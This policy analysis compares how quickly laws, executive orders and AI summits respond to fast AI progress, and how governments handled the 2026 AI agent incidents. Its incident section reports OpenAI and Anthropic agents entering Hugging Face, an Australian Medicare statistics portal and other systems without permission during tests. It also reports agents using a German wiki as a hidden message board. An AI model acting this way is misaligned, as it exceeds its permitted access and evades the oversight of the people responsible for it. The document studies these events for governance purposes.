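| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 2026 | First audits 18 months after signing |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Two years of negotiation | 17 May 2024 | Not in force; one ratification of the five it needs |
| US federal law on frontier AI | Several bills | None | None |
| UK law on frontier AI | No government bill | None | None |

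Advances in AI caused part of the delay to the EU's AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 set rules for particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, but none for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They had to add a set of duties for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. Votes, legal checks and translation took almost eight more months.

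If the EU had passed the Act faster, in mid-2022, the law would have been worse, because its rules would have missed the technology that now worries governments most. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy.

The Act also came into effect in stages. Under the timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the first provisions applied in February 2025, others in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that developers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for the first year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about three weeks before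 the Commission gained those powers.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. In some of the requests, the office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

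If a company's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, order changes and eventually impose a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November campaigners were still asking EU leaders to make sure the office would go beyond requests. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. Building that capacity will take time too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

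### Faster laws in American states

California's SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The legislature did not have to decide what a good framework contains, which saved a great deal of negotiation. The debate over SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also gave the legislature a head start. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, so California took almost two years in total to get a frontier AI law into force.

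Most of the delay in New York's RAISE Act came after the legislature voted. Lawmakers passed the bill in June 2025, about three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect more than a year later.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits, but the first ones aren't due until 18 months after the governor signed the law. Some of that wait is reasonable, because few firms know how to audit a frontier developer and developers need time to prepare. Still, the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire outside auditors within about three months. That promise is weaker than the Illinois requirement because the Accord has no penalty for missing the deadline.

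Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Executive orders and voluntary agreements fill some of the gap, but a later president can withdraw them. More than two years after the July 2024 election, the British government has still not introduced a bill for the AI rules it promised. A table of enacted laws can easily understate delay because it leaves out cases like these, where no law has passed yet.

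### The Council of Europe convention

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, worked on it for two years. The treaty requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to be open about AI-generated content, but it does not limit how capable a model may become.

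Foreign ministers adopted the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, and governments could sign it from 5 September. By late October 2026, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Ukraine, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, almost exactly two years after the ministers adopted it.

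The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, there is a three-month wait, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth party ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

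Even then, the convention might change little for AI companies. Each party can choose how it deals with private companies, and the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to them through the AI Act. The convention would add more in countries without such a law, but none of them has ratified it. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed. The missing ratifications depend on national governments and parliaments making time for them, and without a deadline they have little reason to hurry.

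### How much AI changes while a law is on its way

METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison between the pace of law and the pace of AI. Over *t* days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), with the doubling time *d* now also in days. METR's long-run doubling time, based on models released since 2019, is 196.5 days. For the EU's AI Act, the calculation is:

- 1,198 days ÷ 196.5 days = about 6.1 doublings
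- 2^6.1 = about 68

When the Act entered into force, AI agents could thus handle software tasks nearly 70 times as long as when the Commission proposed it. The first requests for information came on 24 August 2026, 1,951 days after the proposal. That is enough time for 9.9 doublings in task length, an almost thousandfold increase.

The long-run rate fits the years from 2021 to 2024, but progress has been faster since then. The table below therefore also shows growth for a doubling time of four months, the shortest in the range given in the UN panel's report.

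| Process | Length | Growth at 196.5 days | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon deadline for deploying new models | 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| EU Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 250 days | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| California SB 53, introduction to entry into force | 359 days | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months | 5.6 times | 16 times |
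| Illinois SB 315, signing to first audits | 18 months | 7 times | 23 times |

For Illinois, 18 months at the faster rate is 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold increase. The first auditors may therefore have to examine systems very different from the ones legislators had in mind. At the slower rate, the increase is only sevenfold.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete, so a horizon 23 times as long does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. Some risks may hardly change as the horizon grows, while others could appear suddenly once agents can finish a particular kind of attack without help.

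The forecasts are also hard to check. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. If the horizon grew 23-fold from 16 hours, it would reach about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, which is too long to measure with those tasks.

The calculation is useful for finding the parts of a law that depend on a technical detail, which progress can overtake, but it doesn't show that the law itself is out of date. The duty to report a serious incident, for example, makes as much sense for an agent that works for a week as for one that works for an hour.

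### How the training-compute threshold aged

In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 training operations for models with systemic risk. GPT-4 was then one of very few models above it. The negotiators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while tests of dangerous capabilities were still unreliable.

The threshold then became less accurate in two ways. First, chips improved and companies spent more, so many more models crossed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. Some of them were no longer near the frontier, and the threshold was not meant to cover them.

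Second, developers learned to build better models with less compute. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it said performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek published enough detail for anyone to estimate the training compute. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model that is used for a given piece of text) and each token (a short piece of text):

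- 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's model took a third of the computation set as the Act's threshold, yet it was stronger than the original GPT-4, which was above the threshold at about 2 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. The threshold was therefore already out of date when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

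The threshold also misses the gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. And distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that stays well below the threshold.

The Act is still useful because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. But designation removes the main advantage of a numerical threshold, that a company can tell in advance whether the rule applies. Officials also have to assess each model, which takes expertise that the threshold was supposed to let them do without.

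California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 operations, and counts the compute that developers use for later improvements to a model. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. This should help the law stay current for longer, though only the legislature can act on a recommendation. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but this limit exempts small firms from those duties even when cheaper compute lets them reach the threshold.

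A number written into law can still be useful if the law also specifies who must replace it and how soon, because companies and officials can work with it from the first day. By contrast, lawmakers left the question of how to regulate AI agents to later interpretation. After the EU's AI Act had been in force for some time, the European Commission still described its thinking on the question as "only preliminary".

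### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

Executives can act much faster than legislatures, especially when they give orders to their own staff. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the American military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. At either doubling time, the time horizon grows by less than a fifth in 30 days, so the military would always be using models close to the newest.

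That speed leaves little time for checks before deployment. Testers can run a standard set of tests in a month, but are less likely to find faults that appear only after long use or in unusual conditions. They also have less time to examine how a model behaves in military work, which its developer may not have tested. The developer chooses the release date, so a private company decides when the Pentagon's 30 days begin.

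Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, notes that the directive leaves congressional oversight and existing legal limits in place. Congress can still hold hearings and withhold funding, but it would usually do so after soldiers had started using a model, when removing it would be more disruptive. Courts are even less likely to intervene early, because few people outside the military could show that a deployment had harmed them.

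The voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 could recover some of the lost time by giving officials up to 30 days' access before release, for as many as 60 days in all. But if a developer stayed out of the scheme, the Pentagon would have only the 30 days after release.

The comparison with legislation also has limits, because the Pentagon told its own employees to use a product, while the EU and the American states imposed duties on private companies that could challenge them in court. A government's executive branch needs legal authority to impose such duties. In October 2023, the Biden administration used an old defence production law to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order came within a year of ChatGPT's release, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day in office in January 2025. By contrast, a new government cannot drop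 the EU's AI Act without another vote in the European Parliament and among the member states.

Enow warns against envying authoritarian speed. She argues that governments without independent oversight can deploy AI quickly but also repeat their mistakes on a large scale, citing Chinese COVID-tracking apps that wrongly confined people. Chinese regulators did move quickly on generative AI, publishing draft rules in April 2023 and having them in force that August. But these were agency rules, and democratic agencies can also move fast once a legislature has given them the power, as the AI Office did three weeks after receiving its powers.

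Among other reforms, she suggests that elected politicians set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The EU takes a similar approach with its Code of Practice. At the Pentagon, this might mean that an independent testing body outside the chain of command could stop the 30-day clock when it finds a serious fault. The military would still get most models quickly.

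### Do legislatures postpone duties faster than they create them?

The Omnibus amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth of the time the AI Act took. It is best known for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. This suggests that politicians act faster when industry wants relief than when the public needs protection.

The EU hurried to amend its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Parliament agreed on its amendments on 26 March 2026, and by 13 May the member states had promised in writing to accept a compromise, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament approved the result on 16 June. The member states followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, as Garrigues'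 *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* reports. Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have applied six days later. To meet that deadline, the EU had the amendment take effect three days after publication, compared with 20 days for the AI Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the slow creation of national authorities as well as the late technical standards, and says that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. It moved the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had first wanted to make the delay depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. The EU may face the same problem again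 if the standards are still late in 2027.

But the two laws are hard to compare fairly, because the AI Act created a whole system of regulation and the Omnibus changed parts of an existing one. The Omnibus also faced an approaching deadline that forced everyone to decide, and no such deadline existed in 2021. A better comparison is California's SB 53, which created new duties and took 265 days from introduction to signature, while the Omnibus took 231 days to reach the same stage.

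The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X after sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban was law by the end of July and applied from 2 December, less than a year after the scandal.

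So the EU can create a duty quickly when the harm is visible, few people defend the product and a suitable bill is already before Parliament. Frontier AI risks rarely meet all three conditions. Many of the worst harms have not happened yet, the products are useful, and their makers are large employers and investors. It may also have helped the ban that the bill had to pass by August for other reasons.

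The postponement worked as soon as it entered into force, because companies only had to stop preparing for the old date. New duties need technical standards, trained officials and often auditors before they change what companies do. Even if a legislature passed both kinds of law equally fast, the postponement would therefore work sooner than the new protections, unless the legislature paid for the staff and started work on the standards before the law passed.

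## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Governments can mostly choose when to legislate, but in the summer of 2026 they also had to react to events, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems they had no permission to use. The dates of these cases show how long a government took to learn of each event and how long it then took to act. A long first delay suggests that the government lacked information, and a long second one suggests that its own procedures slowed it down.

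### What happened

The main incidents took place while the companies were testing their own models. The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had real-time monitoring, but Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a partner had left these tests uncovered.

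OpenAI also searched its records back to November 2025. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search was costing the company over $500,000 a day.

Outsiders found some cases first. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered that agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board, and then traced agents apparently built by OpenAI to more websites.

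### The Australian case

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament on 23 November record what followed, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the dates.

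| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
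| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's 18 recommendations | 145 |

The first interval is therefore 84 days, or 83 in Australian time, because it was already 19 June there. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew about it for at least another 29 without telling the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first but now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether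 Altman knew about the breach then.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the email for about a day and a half. The agency reasonably checked the claim before alarming ministers, and it took the portal offline the day it confirmed the flaw. But it rated the incident as low impact, and the news took nine days to reach Albanese's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after a minister's staffer asked whether anyone had told it.

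The breach did little harm, but the flaw stayed open for 89 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke's warning that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a security flaw but now need only around ten hours with AI. By that estimate, someone with worse intentions would have had plenty of time to exploit this one.

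### Hugging Face and the Anthropic cases

Governments learned about the attack on Hugging Face much sooner because the victim noticed it and disclosed it. By 23 July, President Trump's top technology adviser was following the case and members of Congress had proposed two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). One would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

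The European Commission said on 31 July that it had held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later, and Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry with a letter to Altman on 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

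In the table, we assume that governments had learned of each case by the time the company or victim disclosed it. For Hugging Face, the second interval starts on 20 July, the date of OpenAI's finding.

| Incident | From event to knowledge | From knowledge to action |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 84 days | 5 days to closing the portal, 26 to the hearing |
| Hugging Face | 7 days to news of the breach, 11 to OpenAI's finding | 3 days to the bills in Congress, 35 to the EU requests, 51 to the Senate inquiry |
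| Anthropic's three cases | Three to four months for the earliest | 1 day to confirmation of talks with the Commission, 25 to the EU requests |

The EU figures are the least certain. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office sent its requests about these incidents after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the office was following advice from scientific experts who met on 9 October. If so, the interval for Hugging Face would be at least 81 days. In Dublin on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described requests that covered the same subjects as the August requests, so they were probably the same ones. In that case, they were also partly a routine start to enforcement. krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der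 Sicherheit* reports that all the large developers, including Google, received requests.

The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure.

### What the inquiries produced by December

Australia went furthest. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and a law requiring companies to manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and let outsiders test their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that details of the new national standards are due by the end of 2026 and that the government will bring them to parliament in 2027. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings,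 and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

Several of the recommendations are weaker than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Officials are also to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

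The parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October, six days after the hearing. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, much as Anthropic has since done with METR. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee also asked for a standing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new rules, and for security agencies to see new models early if a company wants to train them in Australia.

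OpenAI has apologised but is unlikely to face a penalty. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, though Marles had said in September that the case raised questions about whether it had. Without an investigation, no court will rule on the question.

The European Commission had found no violation and imposed no fine by mid-October, and in late November campaigners were still urging the AI Office to go beyond requests. The Commission may not have the power to punish anyone for these incidents. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the incidents. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging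 Face. If the Commission fines a company on that basis, the company will probably challenge the fine in court.

Neither of the July bills has become law in the United States. Hawley's inquiry can uncover documents and embarrass a company, but a Senate subcommittee can't fine anyone. He will lose the chair in January, when the Democrats take over the Senate, and his successor will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

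### Missing information or slow deliberation?

Missing information caused nearly all the delay in closing the hole in the Medicare portal, accounting for 84 of the 89 days. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. For a new law, deliberation will take longer than those 84 days. Even a bill introduced on 1 January 2027 would come 113 days after the email, and parliament would still have to debate it.

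In the Hugging Face incident, governments had the basic facts within 11 days, and most of the delay came afterwards. The AI Office took 35 days to respond, and it had no enforcement powers for the first 13 because legislators had decided two years earlier when those powers would start. The Senate took 51 days to open an inquiry, although it needed no new powers to do so.

The two intervals are also less distinct than they appear in the table. A government can know that an incident happened without knowing enough to act on it. The AI Office asked questions because it found the companies' accounts inadequate, and Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". So some of the time that looks like slow deliberation was spent trying to get information from the companies.

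Three cases are too few for an average, and they are not a fair sample because they became known only when a company or a victim came forward. Incidents that nobody has discovered are missing, so the known cases probably make governments look better informed than they are. The harm was also small. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and a government would presumably respond faster to a hospital shutdown than to a leak of aggregate statistics. The cases do show that an agency can act within days when it knows what is wrong and already has the authority to fix it, as Services Australia did when it switched off its own portal.

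### Duties to report incidents

After the discovery of the German wiki, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, Fortune (2026) reports. This is only partly true, because the EU's Code of Practice already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and California's SB 53 also requires such reports. But California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, which none of these cases did. Reports under these rules go to the EU's AI Office or the state of California, so the Australian government would not have learned through either rule that an agent had entered its website.

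OpenAI says it would support a mandatory reporting rule in Australia. It has also promised to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the email.

A legal deadline could save more time. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under a similar Australian rule, the government would have known about the breach by 15 August at the latest, 58 days after it happened. The company took 55 of those days to discover the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery would do little to shorten that delay. To discover breaches sooner, companies would have to watch their agents more closely during tests. OpenAI told the committee that it has added monitoring that lets staff stop a training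 run if a model goes online when it shouldn't.

Companies may also be less willing to look for incidents if each one they find could lead to a fine. The Australian review therefore recommends exploring legal protection for those who promptly report incidents, including near misses. Too much protection, however, could let a company escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it. One answer is to bar the report from being used as evidence but still let the regulator punish a failure to take reasonable precautions.

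Governments can also get information from sources other than the companies. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and the Nightingale collective found its cases without any legal powers. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could eventually carry warnings between governments.

Reports are useful only if they reach someone who understands them, and Australia's tip-off address did not ensure that they would. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. The government has not yet said how soon companies will have to report.

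## What the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi achieved

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, the company responsible, but no international rule had required OpenAI to report it. The AI summits would have been a natural place to agree on such a rule, since governments, frontier companies and scientists all attend. After four summits, governments have adopted several declarations but no legal duties. The early declarations dealt directly with severe risks from frontier AI, but the latest, which has about three times as many signatories as the first, barely addresses them.

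### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the first summit to draw attention to the speed and dangers of AI progress, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers by the Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA on hosting a later summit. He kept the guest list short. US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Elon Musk came, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. When some members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China, he replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

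On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. The group warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and was particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also recognised that developers might lose control of models that do not act as people intend.

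The promises were much milder than the warning. Governments agreed to identify the risks they shared, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies on testing new models before and after release. China had accepted a common description of the danger but had no part in this practical arrangement. Much the same division appeared six months later.

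### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Leaders met online on 21 May, and ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which supported cooperation between AI institutes. Ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU supported their longer statement.

The ministers' statement is the most specific text on severe risks that the series has produced. The dangers it lists include models that give terrorists or other non-state groups real help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless developers added safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit in France.

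China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Beijing offered no detailed public explanation, so its reasons can only be inferred. China had endorsed similar warnings at Bletchley, so the subject alone cannot explain the refusal. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was also among the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul.

The setting probably mattered more. The leaders' declaration came from the United States and its partners, and much of the practical work was to go through national AI institutes, and China did not yet have one. China also prefers to work through the UN, where it has more support from developing countries. Six weeks after Seoul, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping those countries build AI capacity.

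### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit and co-chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The summit focused on AI in the public interest, and UVEK and EDA observe that France also used it to present itself as a centre of innovation. Governments tried to outbid one another with promises of investment, some worth more than 100 billion.

More than 60 countries, including China, India and Japan, joined the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They wanted to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, improve the future of work and reduce AI's environmental costs. On safety, they commended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the reliability of information. The statement does not mention catastrophic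 harm, biological weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The British government said it did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

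The Trump administration published no detailed objections to the wording. The best evidence of its reasons is Vance's speech in Paris against excessive regulation, which was hard to reconcile with a statement on inclusive, sustainable AI and stronger international coordination. A firmer text on governance might have satisfied Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

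### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and it wanted the event to focus on the benefits of AI for the whole world. Delegations came from more than 100 countries and included over 20 heads of state or government and about 60 ministers. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, and more than 300 exhibitors took part in a trade fair next to the talks. Critics complained that company executives had their own high-level meeting with political leaders, while labour and human rights groups had no equivalent.

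Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. The revised draft that EU governments received nine days before the leaders met helps explain how India won the support of both (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The draft does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. One of India's seven working groups had been on "safe and trusted AI", but the corresponding part of the draft is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

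The draft created several new platforms, such as a shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI and a network of scientific institutions. Governments would only "take note of" or "recognise" these platforms, so endorsing the draft would not commit them to join or pay.

The United States could accept the draft declaration because its section on trust favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and the draft contained none. China could point to the draft's support for national sovereignty, affordable access to AI resources and open-source AI, all of which it also promotes at the UN. The draft would not have let foreigners inspect AI developers in either country or slowed the developers' work. Governments could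 still change the wording after 10 February, but the adopted declaration kept the draft's main phrase on trust, a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI.

Published counts of the endorsers range from 88 to 91. India's first total of 88 combined 86 countries with two international organisations, so reports of "88 countries" are slightly wrong. The higher figures came later, most likely because more governments joined after the summit closed.

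| Summit | Host's main aim | Endorsers of the main text | Notable absences | Severe risks from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Attention to safety risks | 28 countries and the EU | None among those invited | "Catastrophic" harm, loss of control |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China | Named dangers, plans for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | AI in the public interest, investment in France | More than 60 countries | United States, Britain | Praise for the earlier summits |
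| New Delhi, 2026 | Benefits of AI for all countries | 88 to 91 countries and organisations | Neither the United States nor China | None in the draft of 10 February |

### Did the series lose its safety purpose because it grew?

The safety language weakened as the list of signatories grew, but the growth may not have been the cause. At Bletchley, governments as different as those of China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic". Seoul had about the same number of signatories and produced a more specific text.

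The agenda changed in Paris, where France chose a broader one. UVEK and EDA write that industrial countries still dominated the summit and that, apart from India's, few representatives of the Global South attended, so poorer countries had not taken over the agenda. That same winter, a president who opposed international regulation took office in the United States. The United States would probably have refused to sign a strong safety text anyway.

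The summits' growth seems to have affected the text agreed in New Delhi. A host who wants as many endorsements as possible has to remove whatever any important government objects to, and India wanted both the United States and China to endorse the text. Both could sign it because it required almost nothing of either.

The wider membership brought the new members a summit hosted by one of their own and a declaration about their priorities, such as affordable computing power and training for workers. This was a change from the years when most countries had no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. But the draft attached no money to any of these aims. If poorer countries do not get computing time, models or trained staff through the new platforms by the next summit, they will have gained little beyond a place in the talks.

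The summits also no longer need to be broad, because the UN's Global Dialogue is now open to every country. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued before the Paris summit that no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems, and that the series should keep them as its main subject. Their case is stronger now that the Dialogue can discuss everything else.

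Summits also have some room to pursue both safety and wide membership. The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers, with different signatories. India could likewise have let a smaller group publish a separate text on severe risks without asking all 88 endorsers to agree, though it would have faced some awkward questions about who had stayed out.

### What would have happened without the summits

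Governments and companies often save announcements for a summit, so the timing of an announcement doesn't show that the summit caused it. The clearest effect of the summits is the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 had published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit, so the rich democracies would have had some common principles without the declaration, but not China's signature. The International AI Safety Report also exists because governments commissioned it at Bletchley.

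The summits had a mixed effect on companies. In Seoul, a group of them promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the deadline can only have sped up companies that didn't yet have a framework. Similarly, Britain already had a government team working on frontier models before Bletchley, but the summit gave Britain a reason to turn the team into a permanent institute and other countries a reason to copy it.

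Velasco and colleagues also credit the first two summits with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies and providing a basis for the EU's Code of Practice. Their evidence includes a workshop with summit organisers, who know what happened in private but have an obvious interest in believing that their work mattered. The AI Act called for a code regardless of the summits, but the earlier commitments probably made it easier to write.

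The investment promises are the weakest evidence that the summits achieved anything. In New Delhi, Microsoft announced that it was "on track" to invest $50 billion in AI for lower-income countries by the end of the decade, so its plan was older than the summit. Cheap nuclear power attracted investors to French data centres, and they would have remained interested without a summit. One exception is Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that France and its partners launched in Paris with $400 million. Its size or timing would be hard to explain without the summit.

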